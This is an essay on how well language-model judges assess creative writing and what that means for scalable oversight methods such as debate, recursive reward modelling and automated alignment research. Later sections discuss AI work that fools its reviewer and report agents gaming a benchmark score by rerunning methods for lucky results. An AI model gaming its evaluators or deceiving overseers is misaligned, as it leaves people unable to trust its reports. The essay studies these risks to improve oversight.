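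Someone who wants a new story doesn't have a professional version to use as a reference, and a judge may mark down a good story for taking a different approach from the reference. References are therefore more useful for testing models than for choosing between drafts. They also aren't purely human standards, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet filtered the professional texts for quality, and the researchers replaced 10.5% of them with model-written texts that had won blind comparisons.

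Removing the rubric lowered agreement to 75%, although rubrics made almost no difference for creative writing in LongJudgeBench. A rubric may help more when the judge has a reference, because the rubric specifies what to compare.

Judges also need less help when a text's requirements are stated exactly. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested judges on checking texts against specific writing requirements. On the measure that separated the judges most, a zero-shot judge with 72 billion parameters scored 78.7, a trained judge with 7 billion scored 78.0, and human raters scored 79.4. A zero-shot judge with 7 billion parameters scored only 60.9, so a larger model can replace training for this kind of checking.

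A writer's requirements are often vague at first. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people write a rubric, shows how GPT-4.1 scores a text against it, and explains each score. If users disagree with a score, they can change the rubric and try again. For example, someone writing an advertisement might notice that the rubric has no criterion for creativity and add one.

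In experiments where 48 people revised essays and 36 wrote rubrics, the tool produced the largest improvements, and users found its feedback the most helpful. But model judges gave the quality scores, so part of the improvement may come from users learning what such judges reward. The researchers also compared GPT-4.1's scores for 640 student essays with experts' scores. Agreement on the total score was 0.68, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less. Among the individual criteria, agreement was highest for language use (0.66) and lowest for content (0.52). This comparison used a standard rubric, so it can't show whether a user's own rubric helps a judge predict which draft that user will prefer.

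### Asking in both orders

Showing the judge each pair in both orders requires no human work and only doubles the computation. If the judge can give probabilities, researchers can average the two, as Nik Khah and Bahreini did. For example, if the judge gives a story an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, the average is 57.5%, a slight preference for that story. Averaging cancels out any constant bonus for being first. It can't correct a preference that stays the same in both orders, such as one for AI style.

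### Why a panel of models can't outvote a shared taste

A panel of models from different companies reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. But averaging helps only with errors that differ between judges.

Suppose readers prefer a human story to an AI story by 0.3 points. Each judge estimates this difference with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. In one case the judges have no shared bias, and in the other they all give the AI story an extra 0.5 points for its style. The table shows how often their average estimate favours the human story.

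| Number of judges | No shared taste | Shared taste for AI style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 42% |
| 9 | 82% | 27% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 2% |

As the panel grows, the independent errors shrink but the extra 0.5 points does not, so a larger panel chooses the wrong answer more consistently. For example, a panel of the five models that judged the product descriptions would usually have chosen GPT-4's, though people usually preferred the human-written ones.

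Researchers estimate how much a panel is worth from the average correlation ρ between its members' errors. For k judges, the equivalent number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A panel of judges can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent judges, however large it is, where ρ is the average correlation between its members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one statement follows from another, or which explanation fits a situation. A hundred people had answered each question, and the majority answer counted as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

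The panel scored about the same as its best judge on the main dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Identifying the best judge requires some labelled examples, but labelling a small set may be a better use of resources than adding eight more judges.

Using stronger models doesn't solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a set of chatbot answers had a correlation of 0.56. Although different companies built them, the three models together were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models can help, because their mistakes are different. On a set of answers labelled for safety, a majority vote of six leading models reached 67.3%, and adding five small open models raised this to 71.3%.

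Neither study tested judgments of taste, but evidence that models share a taste suggests that their errors could be at least as closely related in those judgments. A judge trained on readers' choices might add more independent information to a panel than another general-purpose model.

Some differences between judges, such as how strict they are, are easy to correct. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which compares the creativity of 83 models, uses judges from three companies and adjusts for each one's strictness. The adjustment makes scores from strict and lenient judges comparable, but it can't detect a preference that all three judges share.

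### Testing the judge on damaged text

Anyone can also test a judge without human labels by damaging a text and checking whether the judge prefers the original. The simplest way is to scramble a story's words, and Nik Khah and Bahreini used only 60 pairs of original and scrambled stories per judge. Some kinds of damage are too easy to detect, though. All their judges preferred a full story to its first sentence at least 95% of the time, including those that failed the scrambled-word test when asked about creativity.

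A harder test uses damage that a careless reader might miss. Chakrabarty and colleagues took paragraphs that professionals had improved, undid all the edits, then restored them one at a time. The median score from their judge rose by about 0.2 points with each edit, although the judge had trained only on paragraphs with all the edits or none. The pseudo-literary nonsense that The Star described would make another good test, because a judge that recognises scrambled words can still reward nonsense for its impressive vocabulary.

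### Whose taste a trained judge learns

The judge trained on professional edits matched crowd preferences only 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Its training contained no crowd preferences, so this result doesn't show that it is a bad judge. The crowd labels may also be noisier than the professional edits, but they weren't random, since o3 matched them 59.6% of the time.

A judge can learn a taste from its training data that no reader expressed directly. To help their judge recognise excellent human prose, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 by creative-writing students published in prestigious magazines, each scored 7.5. The new version therefore learned partly from literary reputation. It gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and models writing from short prompts between 4.8 and 6.6.

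*LitBench* uses votes from a different audience, Reddit users. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of its pairs, they noticed that the winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people upvote for social as well as literary reasons. A judge that predicts these votes accurately could still be a poor guide for a publisher of quiet literary fiction.

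A judge can also learn one person's taste, as the small model did when trained on a single designer's choices of app screens. Few writers will label hundreds of pairs, so personal training suits people who make the same kind of choice repeatedly, such as an editor who commissions short stories every week. Giving a model a few examples takes less work but may not be enough. GPT-4o's average on the Writing Quality Benchmark rose from 40.9% to 54.3% with five examples, and more examples didn't raise it further.

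### When a person should choose

A person should decide when the judge's scores for a pair are close. When the scores of the judge trained on edits differed by half a point or less, an individual expert agreed with it only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the scores differed by more than three points. A person should also decide when the judge's preference changes with the order in which the pair is presented, when nobody has tested the judge on the intended audience, or when only the writer's own taste matters.

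A judge can still save that person some reading. Suppose a model writes 16 drafts, the judge picks the better draft in 60% of pairs, and the person does so in 75%. The bell-curve model gives these gains over the average draft, in standard deviations of quality.

| Method | Drafts the person reads | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks from 16 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Person picks from 4 random drafts | 4 | 0.73 |
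| Judge shortlists 4 of 16, person picks | 4 | 1.05 |
| Person picks from all 16 | 16 | 1.25 |

The shortlist gives the person more than 80% of the benefit of reading every draft, with a quarter of the work. But the person can choose only from the drafts the judge picks, so if the judge favours a house style, most of the shortlist will have it. Replacing one of the four with a randomly chosen draft would make the shortlist only slightly worse, and over time it would show the person what kind of writing the judge tends to discard.

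## Does oversight fail if judging is not easier than generating?

A person can check a shortlist of four stories by reading them, but can't as easily check a million lines of code or the design of a new drug. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI on work that people can't easily check unaided. Most methods use AI to help check the work, and many assume that judging work is easier than producing it. Models' poor judgment of stories and jokes seems to cast doubt on this assumption. How much that matters depends on what the judges in each method have to do.

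### Where the assumption comes from

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended the assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Leike proposed building an AI to do this research while people focus on evaluating its work. This saves time only if evaluation is easier than generation, which Leike considers true in most fields. Football fans can tell who is winning even if they can't play, and shoppers can compare phones even if they can't build one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an example, since a puzzle takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check.

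Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human preferences, similarly argues that delegating alignment research to machines makes sense only if people can evaluate the results well. He makes this argument in the comments on Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022).

"Easier" could mean that judging takes less effort or that people do it more accurately. Leike's main numerical evidence combines the two. It comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the highest-rated papers 94% of the time.

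The reviewers learned something in 12 hours, but much less than the 77% agreement suggests, because two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5%, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.39. The actual committees disagreed on 23% of papers, so each accepted about 11.5% that the other rejected, which is nearly half of the papers it accepted.

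### What oversight methods need from a judge

*Recursive reward modelling* builds up to difficult work in stages. A developer first trains AI assistants on tasks that people can judge, such as finding mistakes in the summary of a chapter. People then use these assistants to judge something harder, such as a whole novel, and their judgments are used to train a reward model. The developer uses the reward model to train an AI that writes novels, and this AI can help people judge something harder still. At every stage, people with assistants must be able to judge the work of an AI about as capable as the assistants.

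In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which has the better case. For example, an editor might read one model's defence of a novel's ending and another's attack on it. Debate works only if following the argument is easier than finding the answer alone. In *AI feedback*, a model judges the answers, and training rewards the ones it prefers. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described easier evaluation as a common theme of methods that train AI to help people supervise.

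These methods rely on different versions of the assumption, and evidence about taste doesn't affect them equally.

| Claim | Where oversight relies on it | Evidence from matters of taste |
|---|---|---|
| People judge better than they produce | Debate and recursive reward modelling | Mixed, and mostly not about models |
| A model judges better than it produces | Self-critique and training on a model's own verdicts | Weak, because few studies compare a model's pick with a random draft |
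| A model's judgment can stand in for people's | AI feedback, and any step that people don't check | Often false for zero-shot judges |

Someone who has never written a good joke may still know which of two jokes is funnier. A model might likewise judge well enough to improve its own writing, but not well enough to replace human judges. For example, it might usually pick one of its own better stories and still choose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones that people prefer.

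Evidence on taste counts most against the claim that a model can stand in for people. It is much weaker evidence on whether people judge better than they produce, since a model's failure to judge jokes doesn't show how well people judge them. The evidence on people is mixed. After brainstorming, they picked ideas that were no better than average, but one researcher seems to have chosen better research ideas from a pool than Claude did.

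### Early measurements of the gap

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured generation, discrimination and critique on the same scale, the average quality of a model's summaries. For generation, the model wrote one summary. For discrimination, it wrote two and kept the one it rated less likely to have faults. For critique, it kept the one with the less serious faults according to its own written criticisms, with a person checking whether each criticism was valid.

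If a model discriminates better than it critiques, it has detected something it didn't explain. This happened with logic puzzles and with summaries, where the gap was about the same for models of every size. The reverse was true for addition and reading comprehension. Some of what a model detects may not be a fault. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the style of a person whose summaries often contain mistakes, and mark down a summary for that reason.

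The criticisms also helped people. In one test, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% with the model's criticisms. When readers judged the model's own summaries, seeing its criticisms lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The share of readers' criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it), so readers were not just accepting more bad ones. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), critique writing improved more with model size than summary writing did.

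This method may be harder to apply to fiction. Saunders and colleagues point out that when people want different things, every piece of work may be open to criticism. But they suggest that a model could list many criticisms and let each person decide which ones matter. For example, a model could tell an editor that a story has little dialogue and an ambiguous ending, and the editor could decide whether either is a fault. The model wouldn't need good taste to do this, as long as it described the story accurately.

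### Later measurements

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied where the gap comes from by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They trained each model on sentences stating the facts, then tested whether it could produce and recognise them. The models consistently learned to recognise facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to other subjects, they also lost the ability to produce the facts sooner than they lost the ability to recognise them.

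To avoid giving credit for guessing, Davidson and colleagues define useful verification as

useful verification = accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)

where α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. The second term is the accuracy of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. It was 50% in the main experiments, where half the proposed answers were wrong.

When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Accepting both is an error when the question is factual, but a judge that accepts two different endings to a story may be right about both. Davidson and colleagues put *aesthetic* gaps between judging and generating in a separate category because nobody can measure the results objectively. Their findings support the idea that a model can judge better than it generates, but only for facts.

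Even when answers are checkable, the advantage may not extend to harder problems. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), models trained on their own feedback to solve puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters got better at puzzles with two or three people, but its feedback was not good enough for it to progress to puzzles with six to eight. The smallest models often revised right answers into wrong ones, while those with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to what they could achieve with a perfect judge. Recursive reward modelling also has to move from easy work to hard work, although people help with the judging.

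How much a judge helps also depends on the strength of the model it oversees. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o to check answers by models of varying ability, and weak to middling models gained most. Song and colleagues explain that a model already right 99% of the time can improve by only one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. A judge that helps today's writing models may therefore help stronger ones less unless the judge improves too.

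### The program that halts

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks people overestimate how generally judging is easier than generating because they extrapolate from a special class of problems. Computer scientists call this class NP, and it consists of problems, such as Sudoku, whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems with easily checked solutions, so we can't conclude from it that checking is easier in general.

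Writing a computer program that halts, or eventually stops running, is Wentworth's example of a task where verifying is harder than generating. Anyone can write such a program, for instance one that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt.

Defenders of the principle reply that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. An overseer who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for a simpler one. They compare the overseer to a buyer who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high. Only a very precise instrument could confirm that a pile is 6.0000001 inches high, but the buyer can ask for a taller pile.

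Wentworth objects that an adversary would look for programs that seem clear but aren't, so the overseer wouldn't know which to reject. The usual answer is that another AI could point out the trick, because checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. Wentworth doubts that this always works. People tend not to notice the cases they can't understand, and juries often misjudge an argument even after a lawyer has explained what is wrong with it.

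Suppose a comedian asks a model for an original joke. The model may write one easily, but the comedian would have to search every joke ever told to be certain that it's new. The defenders' replies work well here, because the comedian can reject anything that sounds familiar and another model can search for earlier versions. If it finds one, the comedian can confirm the match in seconds.

These replies are less useful for deciding whether the joke is funny. A critic may correctly say that the joke is disjointed, but some audiences like disjointed jokes. Rejecting every doubtful case also does more harm in matters of taste. A programmer loses little by choosing a simple program over a clever one, but an editor who rejects every story that seems risky may end up with only familiar ones.

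Leike also argues that an overseer can reject good work as long as it rarely accepts bad work, because an AI can always produce more. But telling a model to be stricter may not produce such an overseer. When Ho and colleagues did so, the models rejected most of the sound research plans too. If there had been equal numbers of sound and flawed plans, the share of approved plans that were sound would have risen only from 55% to 64%.

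### What a buyer doesn't think to check

In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that people often can't easily check much of what they care about. A desk and screen may seem fine in a shop but hold the user's neck at an awkward angle that causes pain only hours later. Buyers don't think to check for this, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it. Wentworth suspects that most household goods have hidden faults like this and expects AI-produced alignment research to have them too. If people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they can't verify, they can't safely leave the whole job to AI.

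Critics reply that this shows only that judging can be hard, which is compatible with the principle that it is easier than generating. A buyer who overlooks a chair's effect on posture would probably build a worse chair. Leike similarly argues that if people can't tell good alignment research proposals from bad ones, they will also struggle to convince one another to adopt a good proposal that a person wrote.

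Wei Dai, a programmer known for work in cryptography, thinks the greater danger is that people are too easily convinced. Informal arguments can look sound but contain hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy shows. Even in cryptography, learning to recognise a secure cipher took much more work than designing one. Dai guesses that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth as much effort as discovering the attacks it had to resist. Christiano still thinks that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than inventing one.

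Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. If evaluation is easier than generation, delegating a task may be better than doing it oneself. But whether the result is safe enough to use depends on how many serious faults the evaluation misses, which a comparison with generation doesn't measure. An overseer who catches 90% of fatal flaws may be far better at judging than at designing and still miss too many for the result to be safe.

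Wentworth's example of buying a fridge is closer to a question of taste. Suppose someone wants the best fridge by their own long-term values. Even if an AI proved mathematically that one fridge was best, they couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about their values were right. Wentworth says this problem lies outside NP. One reader objected that nobody knows how to state the problem precisely, so it isn't a formal problem and its difficulty has little to do with computing.

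Similarly, a writer choosing a title for a novel can check that no other book has it and that it is easy to say, but not whether they will be tired of it in ten years. They may still be better at choosing a title than at inventing one. Lasting appeal also matters less for some works, such as a bedtime story that only has to please a child tonight.

### Work that fools its reviewer

Wentworth's other main objection is that training an AI to win a reviewer's approval also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. A participant in the discussion illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible alignment proposals look promising to a reviewer, but only 2^100 of them would work. Then only one in 2^100 of them would work, and choosing those that look most promising wouldn't help find one that does.

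Christiano replies that the same calculation would imply that almost every persuasive proposal by a human researcher is wrong, which seems too pessimistic. Wentworth answers that people can examine how they arrived at their own ideas, so they can judge those ideas by more than how convincing they look. An AI may reason so differently from people that inventing a plausible explanation would be easier for it than working in a way people could follow.

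The calculation leaves out how a text is found, which matters more than how many bad texts exist. Most of the possible texts that GPT-4.1 would rate as funny may not amuse people, but a comedian doesn't choose from them at random. A model trained to raise GPT-4.1's scores has a different incentive, and in the informal experiment with Qwen it drifted into absurdity.

Christiano accepts that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short. He expects the reverse if the review is longer and the critics are well informed. Extra thinking alone may not be enough to make a model judge reliable, since GPT models rated literary nonsense highly even with reasoning turned on.

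Leike thinks the strong version of the assumption, that people can reliably avoid accepting bad alignment proposals, is probably false. Leike is more optimistic about the weak version, that with AI help, people are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Poor taste in models threatens the weak version only if people rely on the models' overall verdicts rather than on specific claims they can check.

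### When a judge can't explain its verdict

Debate and critique also need a model to put what it knows into words. In one known problem case for debate, a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime. An honest opponent may know from a fast statistical test that the claim is false but be unable to name a divisor, because the test doesn't find one. Leike answers that people can learn how the test works and accept its result as evidence.

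The case is harder when a model's hunch is reliable but the model can't give evidence for it. Leike would reject work that depends on such a hunch, even if that meant using a slower program or having people do the task. For code, that may be a reasonable tradeoff for safety.

In fiction, this rule could discard much of what readers value. In experiments by Spangher and colleagues, a judge limited to criteria people could state or check picked readers' favourite stories less often than one that also learned directly from the texts. An editor may also know a sentence is wrong before knowing why. If debate rewarded only the reasons models could state, it might favour stories with clear plots over those with a distinctive voice.

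### When checking costs as much as producing

Oversight doesn't always require judging to be easier than generating. Leike notes that if software might contain a hidden attack and nobody can safely run it, rewriting it could be easier than finding the flaw. An overseer without the resources to check everything this thoroughly could still check a random sample. Leike wants highly capable systems always to face some chance of supervision.

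Suppose an AI produces 10,000 pieces of work, and 100 of them contain a serious fault. If an overseer checks each piece with a probability of 5% and always recognises the fault, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

If the overseer recognises the fault only half the time, the chance is still about 92%. But if the overseer mistakes the fault for a strength, no amount of checking will reveal it. Sampling can therefore make up for judging that takes a lot of effort, but not for taste that is wrong in the same way every time. Sampling also works only when finding one fault is useful. One fault may be enough to show that a system is untrustworthy, but finding it comes too late if a single missed fault can cause a catastrophe.

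### When success can be measured

AI can already do some alignment research well when success can be scored. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner then tested agents on mitigating ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, flattery and making up facts.

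Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and saw how well each one scored on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so they couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

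Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

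The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose how to measure a failure and agents search for ways to fix it.

Taste mattered less here because the agents didn't have to know in advance which method was best. They could try one, see its score and move on, whereas the models in TASTE had to choose between written proposals without testing them.

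Measurement still required some judgment. Language models graded the answers on some of the benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and scored a separate set of test conversations. People had to choose the benchmarks and inspect examples from each. The check on general abilities also missed a possible decline in instruction following. Scores for this fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the check could reliably detect only larger drops. This is a small example of Wentworth's worry about qualities that buyers don't examine closely enough.

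The agents sometimes tried to exploit the scoring too. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard. A developer can detect such tricks more easily when there is a test to repeat than when the only measure of success is another model's opinion.

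### How much poor taste matters for safety

A model's poor taste may matter little, because many safety questions have parts that people can check. A model that dislikes good poetry could still notice that a program sends passwords to a stranger. If it claims to have found a security flaw but people can't follow its explanation, it can demonstrate the flaw by attacking a test copy of the software. Even disagreements about research proposals are partly checkable. In the discussions Baig and colleagues recorded, about a quarter of them arose because someone had misread a proposal or didn't know about earlier work.

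An overseer can also prevent a disaster without finding the best option. A judge that chooses the duller of two safe research projects wastes time and money, but one that approves a dangerous system could cause far more harm. Accuracy at ranking good stories is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can recognise a serious threat.

Taste matters more before a test exists, when someone must decide which dangers deserve attention, what a benchmark should measure and when an argument is strong enough to act on. Chen and colleagues warn that if no benchmark covers a failure, their agents would have nothing to optimise. A judge that prefers familiar problems could leave a new danger unmeasured.

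The agents' preference for well-known methods gives some reason for concern. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, following an approach from an earlier paper. On power-seeking, 95% trained the model on preferences. This did little obvious harm, since scores kept rising and the agents could switch when another approach did better. But without scores, a model overseeing these agents might favor the same methods and have no reason to look for others.

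Shared errors can also make oversight seem better than it is. Suppose an AI's work contains 100 faults, and the overseer can recognise 80 of them. Training on the overseer's verdicts removes 90% of the faults it recognises and none of the others. The work now has 28 faults instead of 100, but the overseer can recognise only 8 of them, so its detection rate has fallen from 80% to 29%. If it mistakes some of the hidden faults for strengths, training will make them more common.

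Using a model from another company as the overseer may not solve this, because leading models often make the same mistakes. People can help if they give their own verdicts on a sample of the work before seeing the model's. If they see the model's verdict first, they may repeat its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that it was right.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes improving evaluation by having AI systems do large amounts of experimental research on how to supervise and understand other AI systems. He notes in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. Developers could start with the parts that are easier to evaluate and use the results to help judge the rest. For matters of taste, automated researchers could try many ways of training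 a judge, but they would need new human verdicts to tell which judges had improved.
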